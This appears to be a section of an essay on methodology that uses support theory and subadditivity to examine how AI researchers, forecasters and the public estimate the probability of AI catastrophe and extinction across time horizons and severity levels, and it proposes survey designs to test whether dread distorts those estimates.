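| The survey is too small | The confidence interval includes both zero and the difference that people's beliefs imply | A lack of evidence looks like flatness |

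## Checking whether the parts of a disaster add up to the whole

A researcher can divide an event into all its parts, rather than compare it with one narrower event. For example, the next century can be divided into decades, and an AI catastrophe into a takeover, an AI-designed disease and everything else. If the parts don't overlap and leave nothing out, their probabilities must add up to the probability of the whole. People's answers often add up to more, which psychologists call *subadditivity*. Replacing a general description with a list of the ways it could happen is called *unpacking*. Both matter here because a person can give much the same probability for a century as for its first decade, yet give a sizeable probability to each later decade when asked about it separately.

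### Why a list can seem more likely than a summary

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

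Support can come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how well a student fits the stereotype of an engineer (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997, *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*). Dread could add to the support for a disaster, but support theory does not require it.

Unpacking raises support. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, use the example of Joe flying to Miami this year. "For business or for pleasure" adds no information, but it may bring to mind trips that people would otherwise have overlooked, or make those trips seem more important. Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky extended the theory in 1997 to cover a further increase when people judge each part separately. If A₁ and A₂ are the two parts of A, then

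s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose that AI could cause a catastrophe in only three ways, and that no two of them can both happen. All the numbers here are invented, and the support for no catastrophe stays at 90 throughout.

| Description | Support | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| "AI causes a catastrophe" | 10 | 10% |
| "AI causes a catastrophe through a takeover, a new disease or a war" | 12 | 12% |
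| The three ways, each judged by a different group | 6, 5 and 4 | 6%, 5% and 4%, or about 16% in total |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the last row assumes that people who judge one kind of disaster don't think of the other two at all. The event is the same in every row, and nobody has become more worried.

The same process can lower an estimate. If listing the ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe raises the support for that outcome from 90 to 140, the 10% in the first row becomes 7%.

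### What happens when people judge the parts

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave the same possibilities, now split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%. The probability for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

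Another of their experiments is more relevant to time horizon. They gave 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University a description of a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and asked each physician about one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
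| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Adding the first three rows gives a 95% chance that he dies within ten years. The physicians who estimated only his chance of surviving beyond ten years put it at 69%, which implies a 31% chance that he dies sooner. Adding the estimates for shorter periods therefore gives a ten-year risk about three times as high.

People do not generally overrate whatever a question asks about. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students about the same patient, one group gave him a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay and another gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. Support theory predicts this because, with only two possibilities, neither answer lumps several alternatives together. Brenner and Koehler note some exceptions in other studies.

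Terrorism is the closest parallel among dreaded risks. In *Are Risk Assessments of a Terrorist Attack Coherent?* (2005), the psychologist David Mandel found that unpacking an attack into different kinds of attack raised people's estimates of the risk. But people do the same with subjects nobody dreads. Koehler and colleagues told 115 students and staff at Stanford that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major in separate questions, and only seven gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. We should therefore expect subadditive estimates of terrorism or AI disasters even from people who feel nothing about them.

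The size of the excess is no better as a measure of dread, because it depends on the evidence. Take four equally supported possibilities, one of which must be true. Suppose that a person judging one of them gives the other three only a fraction w of the support they would get separately. Each possibility then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 3w), and the total is

T = 4 / (1 + 3w)

With no discount, w is 1 and the total is 100%. If w is 0.8, the total is 118%, and if w is 0.5, it is 160%. Koehler and colleagues proposed that w falls as the evidence for the possibility being judged gets stronger, because people with a good reason to believe one thing look less carefully at the alternatives. Totals were indeed higher when the course fitted all four majors well. In a murder story with five suspects, they also rose when participants read more incriminating evidence about every suspect. Someone who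 has read a great deal about AI takeovers, engineered diseases and cyberattacks may likewise give more subadditive answers than someone who has read nothing. That person may well be more worried too, but worry need not be what makes their answers more subadditive.

Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples of a category had no effect on estimates, while listing atypical ones lowered them. The original form of support theory can't explain this. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tested the idea that people interpret a category in terms of its representative members. If so, typical examples add nothing because people were already thinking of them, while atypical ones can draw attention away from likelier possibilities. Describing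 an AI catastrophe as "a crop fungus designed with AI, a failure of automated dams, or any other AI disaster" might therefore lower the estimate, even though the description still includes a takeover.

### Flat for the whole, generous for the parts

In the earlier example, a person gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years and 12% within a century, which leaves two percentage points for the last nine decades. Suppose a researcher then asks about each of those nine decades separately, and the person says 3% every time. Extinction can happen only once, so the 10% and the nine later answers should add up to 12%, but they add up to 37%. Even if the person meant a 3% chance in each decade if humanity had survived until then, the total would be 32%.

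A person who expects one dangerous transition soon would instead give the later decades probabilities close to zero, and the parts would add up to about 12%. Asking about the parts can therefore distinguish a flat answer based on a belief about timing from one given without thinking about the later decades. It can't show why the person didn't think about them.

The same check works for severity. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 10%, and the chance of extinction at 8%. Those answers imply that 80% of such catastrophes kill everyone. Asked separately, the same person gives 7% to a catastrophe that kills between a tenth and half of humanity, and 6% to one that kills more than half but not everyone. With the 8% for extinction, the parts add up to 21%, not 10%. If the parts are right, only 38% of these catastrophes kill everyone,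 and the original answers were close together because the estimate for the wider event was too low. People who argue that dread flattens answers usually assume the opposite error, that the estimate for extinction is too high.

People can even give a specific event a higher probability than the wider event that contains it, as they did with the flood in California. AI researchers may have done the same when they gave a higher median estimate for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI in general.

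Vividness is enough to produce these patterns. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued that people judge how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Many people can picture a robot uprising because they have seen one in a film, even if they found the film exciting rather than frightening. But the phrase "a global catastrophe caused by AI" brings no particular scene to mind.

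Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. If people judge future disasters the same way, this is another reason the parts would add up to too much, since each part is less likely than the whole. For example, people might give 2% to each of ten scenarios that should get 1%, for a total of 20%, but give 8% to the whole, which should get 10%. Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people exaggerate some causes of death and underestimate others that are equally common. They had expected people to give dramatic causes too much weight and "quiet killers" too little.

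### Do 24 AI risks add up to too much?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study of 24 AI risks mentioned earlier, seems well suited to this check. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. All 24 risks were above 5% even with cost-effective precautions, so they should be at least that high without them. The largest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

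If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them for five years would be at most 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or 11%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 89%. But the combined chance depends on how the risks are related, so even if 89% seems absurd, that isn't enough to conclude that general alarm raised the experts' estimates for every item on the list.

| How the risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 |
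|---|---|
| Every catastrophe also counts as one from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| The risks are independent | At least 89% |
| The risks overlap as little as possible | 100% |

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about that and the outcomes are probably correlated. There is reason to expect that probability to be below 89%.

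The same event can count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helped make a biological weapon would fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The definitions in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also overlap. For instance, power centralization includes greater inequality, which is also a separate risk. Dangerous capabilities got 21.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks got 21.0%. If half of the weapons and cyberattacks catastrophes also count under dangerous capabilities, the chance of a catastrophe under at least one of the two headings is 21.5% + 21.0% − 10.5%, or 32%.

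The other reason is that different catastrophes can share a cause. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI advances very fast. If it does, each of 18 risks has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise none of them will. Each risk then has a 10% chance overall. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but here it is 25%.

Combining average estimates can also overstate the total risk. Suppose half of the experts gave 20% to each of those 18 risks and the other half gave 0%. The average for every risk would be 10%, but even if every expert thought the risks were independent, their average estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 49%, not the 85% calculated from the averages. The real experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one, and few rated the whole list.

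To call the answers subadditive, a researcher would need to know how often one event counts under two headings and how often the catastrophes occur together. The researcher would also need similar experts, using the same definition, to estimate the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2030. Without knowing the overlap, only an estimate below 21.5% would be clearly too low, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of any particular one. Estimates of 40% and 90% would both be consistent with all 24 figures. The 90% estimate is less shocking than it sounds because these catastrophes need not kill anyone.

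The format may also have raised the figures. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what would happen could spread the points evenly and give 20% to catastrophe. The five risks with the highest average severity got between 12.8% and 21.5%. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports 17% for environmental harm, which covers things like the energy use of data centers. That is higher than the 12.8% for false information and not far below the figure for weapons, which are surely more frightening.

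Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to name the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. This suggests that the severity ratings didn't simply record concern, but the evidence is weak because all the experts answered the question about concern, while only those with relevant knowledge rated severity.

### How to run the comparison

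A survey designed for the purpose can avoid these problems.

1. Choose a whole with a clear definition, such as question D in the specimen questionnaire, which asks about a global catastrophe caused by AI by the end of 2126.

2. Divide it into parts that can't overlap. Asking about the *first* such catastrophe makes this easier, because it can begin in only one decade. To divide it by cause, give a rule for mixed cases and include "any other cause". Use likely parts as well as unlikely ones, since a list of oddities may lower the total.

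3. Assign people at random. One group judges the whole, and a separate group judges each part. Another group sees all the parts on one page, together with "no such catastrophe", and gives probabilities that add up to 100%. Tell everyone that other people are judging other outcomes, so that they don't take the question as a hint that their outcome is likely.

4. Repeat the procedure with a dull hazard that has the same number of parts and about the same probability, such as the closure of a tenth of the world's road bridges because of rust, overloading, floods or anything else. Add a hopeful event, such as AI finding cures for most cancers. Afterwards, ask people how worried they are about each event and how easily they can picture it.

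5. For each topic, divide the sum of the parts by the estimate for the whole.

The results for the dull hazard show how much subadditivity to expect without dread. Suppose people give the AI catastrophe 15% as a whole and its parts a total of 30%, a ratio of 2, while for the bridges they give 15% and 24%, a ratio of 1.6. Most of the excess for AI then comes from ordinary unpacking. Dread might explain the rest, but so might vividness or how much people have read about AI. If the hopeful event also had a ratio of 2, there would be little reason to attribute any of the excess to dread.

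This design needs more people than a comparison of two questions because every part adds sampling error to the total. If each set of answers has a standard deviation of 23 points, as in the earlier calculations, detecting a 10-point excess with four parts requires about 207 people in each of five groups, or just over 1,000. Detecting the same excess with a century divided into ten decades requires about 456 people in each of 11 groups, or about 5,000. The dull hazard, the hopeful event and the one-page groups require additional people.

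### When the parts give the better estimate

A forecaster whose estimates for the parts add up to more than their estimate for the whole may reply that the list reminded them of possibilities they had missed. Perhaps they had pictured only a sudden takeover and forgotten about wars or engineered diseases. In that case, the sum of the parts is the better estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking, or listing specific possibilities, to physicians for this reason, and suggest comparing possibilities that are equally specific.

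Their experiments support both sides. The longer list probably helped the Stanford doctors by reminding them of appendicitis, an obvious possibility for pain in the lower right abdomen. The physicians who judged the heart patient needed no such reminder, since everybody knows that a patient might die next year or in five years. Yet every group gave its outcome a higher probability than the frequencies in the medical literature. Singling out one period seems to have made that outcome look more likely, and adding up those answers made the estimate worse.

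The group that sees all the parts on one page helps to tell these cases apart, because everyone in it is reminded of every part but no part stands out. Suppose people give the whole disaster a 15% chance, while the estimates for parts judged separately add up to 30%. If the one-page group's estimates add up to 27%, the people who judged the whole had probably forgotten some scenarios. If they add up to 16%, the excess probably came from judging each part alone.

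A page with four kinds of catastrophe and one line for "no such catastrophe" could raise the total estimate for catastrophe, since someone who spread the points evenly across the five lines would give catastrophe 80%. A second one-page group should see one line for catastrophe and four for its absence, such as "nobody builds AI capable of it" and "people stop it in time". If the estimate for catastrophe falls from 27% in the first group to 8% in the second, the layout of the page is influencing people's answers, and neither total is a reliable guide to what they believe.

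## Applying the test to surveys of AI researchers and the public

Some of the best-known surveys on AI risk contain part of this test because they asked about extinction in more than one way, though none was designed to check whether answers respond to severity and time horizon. Grace and colleagues ran the most useful one in October 2023, randomly assigning each AI researcher one of three extinction questions. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, so the answers may not represent the whole field. That matters less for comparing the questions, because similar groups of people answered each one.

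These answers are three years old, so they show how researchers reacted to wording in 2023, not how dangerous they think AI is today. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer edition from 2024. The 2023 survey had nearly twice as many respondents, which makes small differences easier to detect.

### Three questions about extinction

All three questions were about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The general version had no time limit and covered any such outcome caused by future AI advances. The century version added only the phrase "within the next 100 years". The loss-of-control version also had no time limit, but covered only outcomes that come from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The century and loss-of-control versions each cover a subset of the outcomes in the general version, so neither should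 get a higher probability than the general one.

| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |
| Through loss of control, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 points |

Different people answered each version, so the means would differ a little even if the questions were identical. The standard error measures how large such chance differences tend to be. For two groups with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, it is

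√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Dividing the difference between the means by this figure gives z. If wording made no difference, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

| Comparison | Difference in means | Standard error | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General minus century | 1.8 points | 1.1 | 1.7 | −0.3 to 3.9 |
| Loss of control minus general | 3.2 points | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 to 5.5 |

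### No date against a century

The general and century versions have the same median, and the gap between their means could be due to chance. The 90% interval for that gap runs from about 0 to 3.6 points, so the answers would count as flat under the 5-point limit from the earlier example.

But most respondents had little reason to give different answers. The mean estimate for the next century is 89% of the mean estimate with no time limit. Someone who expects a single dangerous transition, with a 90% chance that it comes within a century and a 10% chance that it comes later, should give an estimate for the century that is 90% of their estimate with no time limit. This view is plausible given the researchers' combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

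Another of their forecasts supports the opposite conclusion. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. If the danger came with that milestone, only a little over half of the risk would fall within a century of the survey, and the mean estimate for that century should have been about 8% or 9%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a hundred years away.

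Leaving out the date causes a further problem. A steady risk, however small, becomes a near certainty over a long enough time, so anyone who believed the risk was steady should answer close to 100%. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less. Some of them presumably thought the danger would pass, but others may have had a particular period in mind. If that period was about a century, the two versions were the same question for them. Comparing the two versions is therefore a weak test of time horizon, and a respondent could easily pass or fail it without having thought about time.

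### Why loss of control scored higher

The loss-of-control result is harder to defend because the narrower event got the higher mean. If the wording had no effect, a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time. The 2022 edition also had a higher mean for loss of control (20.5%) than for the general version (15.7%). Those groups had only about 150 people each, so the 2022 gap alone could be due to chance. Combining the two years, with more weight on the larger survey, gives a gap of about 3.5 points and a z of about 3.2.

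The doubling of the median makes the effect look bigger than it is. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, put the probability at 10% or more. The 51% must belong to the loss-of-control version, the only one with a median as high as 10%. The median therefore doubled when the share of respondents answering 10% or more rose by at most 10 percentage points.

Each researcher saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The excess might come from unpacking, since "inability to control" suggests a way for the disaster to happen, unlike "future AI advances." It might also come from hurried readers misreading the question as "if people can't control advanced AI, how likely is it that this causes extinction?" The answer to that question should be higher because it assumes the loss of control.

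Emotion could also explain this, but only if people dread machines that escape control more than AI disasters in general. To separate these explanations, a survey could add one version about extinction through terrorists' use of AI and another about extinction through a mundane technical failure. If every version that named a cause received higher estimates than the general version, dread of runaway machines would not be needed to explain the result.

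AI Impacts draws a more positive conclusion from the three versions. It argues that if some people put at least 5% on extinction within a century, and others put at least 5% on extinction through loss of control, then the group as a whole must think the total risk is at least 5%, and it calls the finding robust for this reason. The inference is valid for anyone who trusts the answers about the narrower events. But someone who trusts the general version can instead conclude that a 5% risk from all causes rules out a 10% risk from one of them. The rules of probability show that the medians are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

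### "Extremely bad" outcomes

Nearly every respondent also answered a broader question about severity, in which they assumed that there will be machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the same as for the general extinction question.

Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the probability people gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was for extinction or disempowerment. On this reading, the two medians match because the questions describe nearly the same event. A critic could reply that researchers give 5% to any AI disaster a survey describes, which would also produce similar medians.

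The mean probability was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. If permanent, severe disempowerment counts as extremely bad, the wider event got a much lower mean probability than the narrower one. Sampling error can't explain the 7.2-point gap. With this many respondents, it would be more than eight standard errors even if answers were spread as widely as a mean of 9% allows. This is the largest inconsistency in the survey's extinction results, and it doesn't appear in the medians.

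Several things could explain this. Respondents who had to divide 100% among several outcomes, including good ones, probably gave the worst one less than they would have in a separate question. The extinction question also came at the end, after many respondents had considered other dangers of AI. And some people may not think disempowerment is so bad. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that some respondents might even think it good. He then realized he had misread which questions were being discussed, but his suggestion fits this pair better than that one.

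Answers to the two questions also changed differently over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The two means would probably have moved together if the questions measured the same belief. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5% in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, though the figure for a similar question in another survey of researchers was only 2%.

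AI Impacts could learn more from its existing data by dividing each person's probability of extinction or disempowerment by the same person's probability of an extremely bad outcome, since almost everyone answered both questions. Many ratios of exactly 1 would support the view that people took the two to mean the same thing, while many far above 1 would suggest that the format changed their answers. Neither result would show how people separate extinction from a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, because the survey had no question about such a disaster.

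### How the same researchers handled other dates

AI researchers can take time into account when a question makes the time horizon obvious. Grace and colleagues asked how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically within two years, and within thirty years, of machines matching people at every task. They asked the same about AI becoming vastly better than people.

| Event | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years | 30 years if the yearly chance were steady |
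|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% | 96% |
| AI becomes vastly better than people | 10% | 60% | 79% |

The thirty-year answers are lower than a steady rate would imply, but the gap needs no special explanation. A respondent might reasonably think that if a speed-up hasn't happened within ten years, it probably never will.

The survey doesn't support the conclusion that researchers respond to time when they are calm about a subject but not when it frightens them, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Almost identical numbers of respondents answered for the two-year and thirty-year periods, which suggests that the same people answered for both and could compare them, while nobody saw two versions of the extinction question. Thirty years is also fifteen times as long as two, and much of what people expect from advanced AI could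 happen in between, whereas the extinction questions compared a century with no limit at all.

Some respondents gave lower probabilities for later dates than for earlier ones even on much less alarming subjects, such as when AI would be able to fold laundry or write a hit song. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as errors and removed them. They came from 196 people, about 7% of participants, but the share of faulty answers was probably smaller because each person answered several such questions. A few people seem to have misunderstood the task and divided 100% among the dates. Anyone interpreting a few reversed answers about extinction should allow for a similar amount of ordinary confusion.

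The forecasts about tasks and occupations conflict even more. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and nearly seventy years later for occupations. Similar gaps appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they note that the question about tasks included the assumption of no major disruption to science, and that the question about occupations came after several about particular jobs. Dread of AI probably doesn't explain the gap, since it wouldn't make occupations seem so much safer than tasks. These researchers can therefore give badly inconsistent answers for reasons that probably have nothing to do with worry, which weakens the case for blaming worry when their answers about extinction are inconsistent.

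### What the public says about different periods

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 American adults and weighted their answers to represent the country. It asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50. An estimated 9% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities, but we can use them to work out how many people gave different answers for the two periods. For the share to rise from 9% to 22%, at least 13% of Americans must have answered "slightly likely" or below for 10 years and "moderately likely" or above for 50. If nobody moved the other way, that is about three-fifths of those who considered extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, so most of them distinguished between the two periods, at least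 when they saw both questions. The other two-fifths answered "moderately likely" or above both times, though some of them may have gone from "moderately" to "highly" likely.

Embarrassment could have widened the gap. Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess how many other Americans would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who actually did. People may have misjudged each other, but some may have hidden their own view for fear of looking unhinged. If so, they probably did this more often on the 10-year question, because extinction that soon is a more startling claim.

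That month, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about the end of humanity from any cause, over a much wider range of time horizons. Of these, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within the next decade and 51% within the next millennium. Respondents could have taken the time horizon into account even though the share was less than three times as large for a period a hundred times as long. Someone who thinks extinction is "very likely" within a decade can't give a higher answer for a millennium, and 19% of respondents said they were not sure about the longer period.

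In an online survey in July 2018, 395 Americans typed in the percentage chance that humans would go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years. They saw the three questions in random order.

| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean answer | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share of people who answered 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |

The median rises faster than a steady risk would, since 1% for 50 years implies only about 10% for 500. The mean doubles between 50 and 100 years, as a steady risk would predict, and then rises more slowly. If everyone had given the same estimate, 8% for 50 years would imply 57% for 500. But estimates varied widely, and someone who says 50% for the shortest period can at most double it for a longer one, so a steady risk would imply a mean below 57%. There is little sign here that people ignored the time horizon. However, everyone answered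 all three questions, so some may have spaced out their numbers just to keep them in order. Researchers could check this by using only each person's first answer.

None of these polls varied severity. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the closest example, a YouGov poll for Yahoo News in October 2025. Of 1,770 American adults, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought the same of AI destroying humanity. At least a tenth of respondents therefore treated the two outcomes differently. The second outcome doesn't require the first, though, because people could use an AI they fully control to destroy humanity. Neither question specified a date by which the outcome would happen.

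### Whether worried people give flatter answers

Rethink Priorities also measured worry, separately from probability. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked how "concerned" people were that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that answers could reflect how likely people thought the event was, how bad they thought it would be, or how anxious they felt. It instead asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. An estimated 72% worried little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

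Worry was more strongly linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to expecting it to cause extinction. This is weak evidence against the idea that extinction estimates directly measure worry, since the two would then be closely linked. But the question about harm and good may have captured a wider range of concerns, including jobs, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges. People may also feel dread when a survey mentions extinction and then not think about it for weeks, so everyday worry is a poor measure of how they feel while they answer.

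The poll could still support a more direct check, because the same people reported their worry and answered questions about extinction over both 10 and 50 years. The researchers could compare how often worried and unworried people changed their answer between the two periods, but their published findings don't include this comparison.

YouGov's results by age suggest roughly how the test might turn out and how hard the result would be to interpret. Of adults under 30, 62% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of people aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 30% thought extinction likely within a decade, compared with 13% of the older group, but the gap narrowed over longer periods. The share who thought extinction likely must therefore have risen by fewer percentage points in the younger, more concerned group as the period grew.

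We would expect this if worry influenced people's answers, but also if they were reasoning carefully, because people who see a high risk in the first decade have less room to raise their answers for later decades. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare worried and unworried people who gave similar answers for the shorter period. Fewer than 10% of Americans worry a lot, so a poll the size of Rethink Priorities' would include perhaps a few dozen very worried people at each level of probability.

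YouGov also found that naming a cause can increase concern. Before the poll mentioned any causes, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of humanity. Later in the poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. YouGov overstates this result by calling it an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more probable than a general one that includes it. Concern isn't a probability, and people had spent longer thinking about extinction by the time the poll named causes. Still, the result resembles AI researchers' higher score for loss of control.

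### The comparison that is still missing

No published survey of AI researchers or the public appears to have randomly assigned people to a ten-year or a hundred-year version of the same AI extinction question and asked for a percentage. Nor does any appear to have compared literal extinction from AI with the death of more than a tenth of humanity in this way. Newer research has repeated the old wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that everyone in the Harvard audience answered the same undated question in 2026. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range after a talk and discussion about why AI might kill everyone. If half of them had seen a ten-year version, the organizers could have checked whether the event raised both estimates by the same amount.

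AI Impacts could run the comparison most easily, by adding a ten-year version of the question to its next survey. The 2023 forecasts can be used to estimate how large the difference should be. Researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the chance by 2033 was between the two. If the danger comes from reaching that milestone and is the same whenever that happens, less than half of the total risk falls within ten years. The mean answer for ten years should then have been below about 8%, at least 6 points lower than the 14.4% for a century. Groups of about 660 people, as in 2023, would be large enough to detect that gap.

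A version about the death of more than a tenth of humanity would be just as easy to add, but the expected gap is harder to calculate. The survey has never included a question about how often researchers think such a disaster would kill everyone, so it would need to add one.

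## Applying the test to forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Organizers of forecasting panels have asked the same people about several dates and about disasters of different sizes, which allows two comparisons that surveys of AI researchers lack. The newest answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

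### Three dates and two speeds of progress

In the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity in each of two scenarios. In one, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the other, progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant. The table gives the median expert's answers and the yearly hazard rates they imply, counting from mid-2026.

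| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Yearly rate since the previous date | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Yearly rate since the previous date | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

These answers rise with the time horizon. If the risk under rapid progress kept its initial rate, it would grow from 1% by 2030 to 5.3% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The experts' figure for 2050 almost exactly matches this projection, and their figure for 2100 is a third lower. A lower rate after 2050 is easy to defend, since people who have lived with very capable AI for twenty years will probably have learned something about controlling it.

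The rapid-progress answers fit less well with the idea of one dangerous transition. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI already rivals the best humans by 2030, so someone who expected that step to bring the danger would put most of the risk before 2030 or soon after. In the median answers, nine-tenths of the risk comes later. The experts may think the danger lasts as long as powerful AI is in use, or that a disaster on this scale takes years to develop.

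With slow progress, the rate more than doubles after 2030, as it should if slow progress delays dangerous AI. The drop after 2050 is harder to explain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in an earlier wave, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, by 2050. Slow progress would presumably delay AGI, and much of the danger with it. But 1% and 2% are round numbers, and a small change in either would remove the drop.

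The experts also gave estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without assuming either speed of progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Both figures fall between those for slow and rapid progress, as they should.

Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplied the estimates by about 12 for 2030 and by five for the later dates. Someone answering from dread might also raise their estimates this way, because AI that outperforms everyone is more frightening than a good assistant. The estimates for catastrophe from any cause are more informative. With rapid progress, the median expert put that risk at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%, which suggests a total of about 7%. That leaves around 5 percentage points for other causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics,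 in both scenarios. Dividing one median by another is crude, but assuming faster progress seems to have raised the experts' estimates of AI risk without making them more pessimistic about other dangers.

Medians can hide what individuals did, though. These three imaginary forecasters would produce exactly the panel's rapid-progress figures.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 0% | 5% | 5% |
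| Dan | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Eve | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Cleo thinks all the risk falls between 2030 and 2050, Dan puts nearly all of it after 2050, and Eve gives the same answer every time. Real experts also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. The institute could check whether individual answers change with the time horizon by publishing how many people gave equal answers for 2050 and 2100.

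### A disaster with fifty deaths

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

An AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would count as such an event, so the two are nested. Dividing the experts' 2% for the catastrophe by their 62% for the smaller event gives 3%. The experts clearly distinguished between the two, but this test is easy to pass. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, and only someone paying very little attention would give similar probabilities for that many deaths and for 50.

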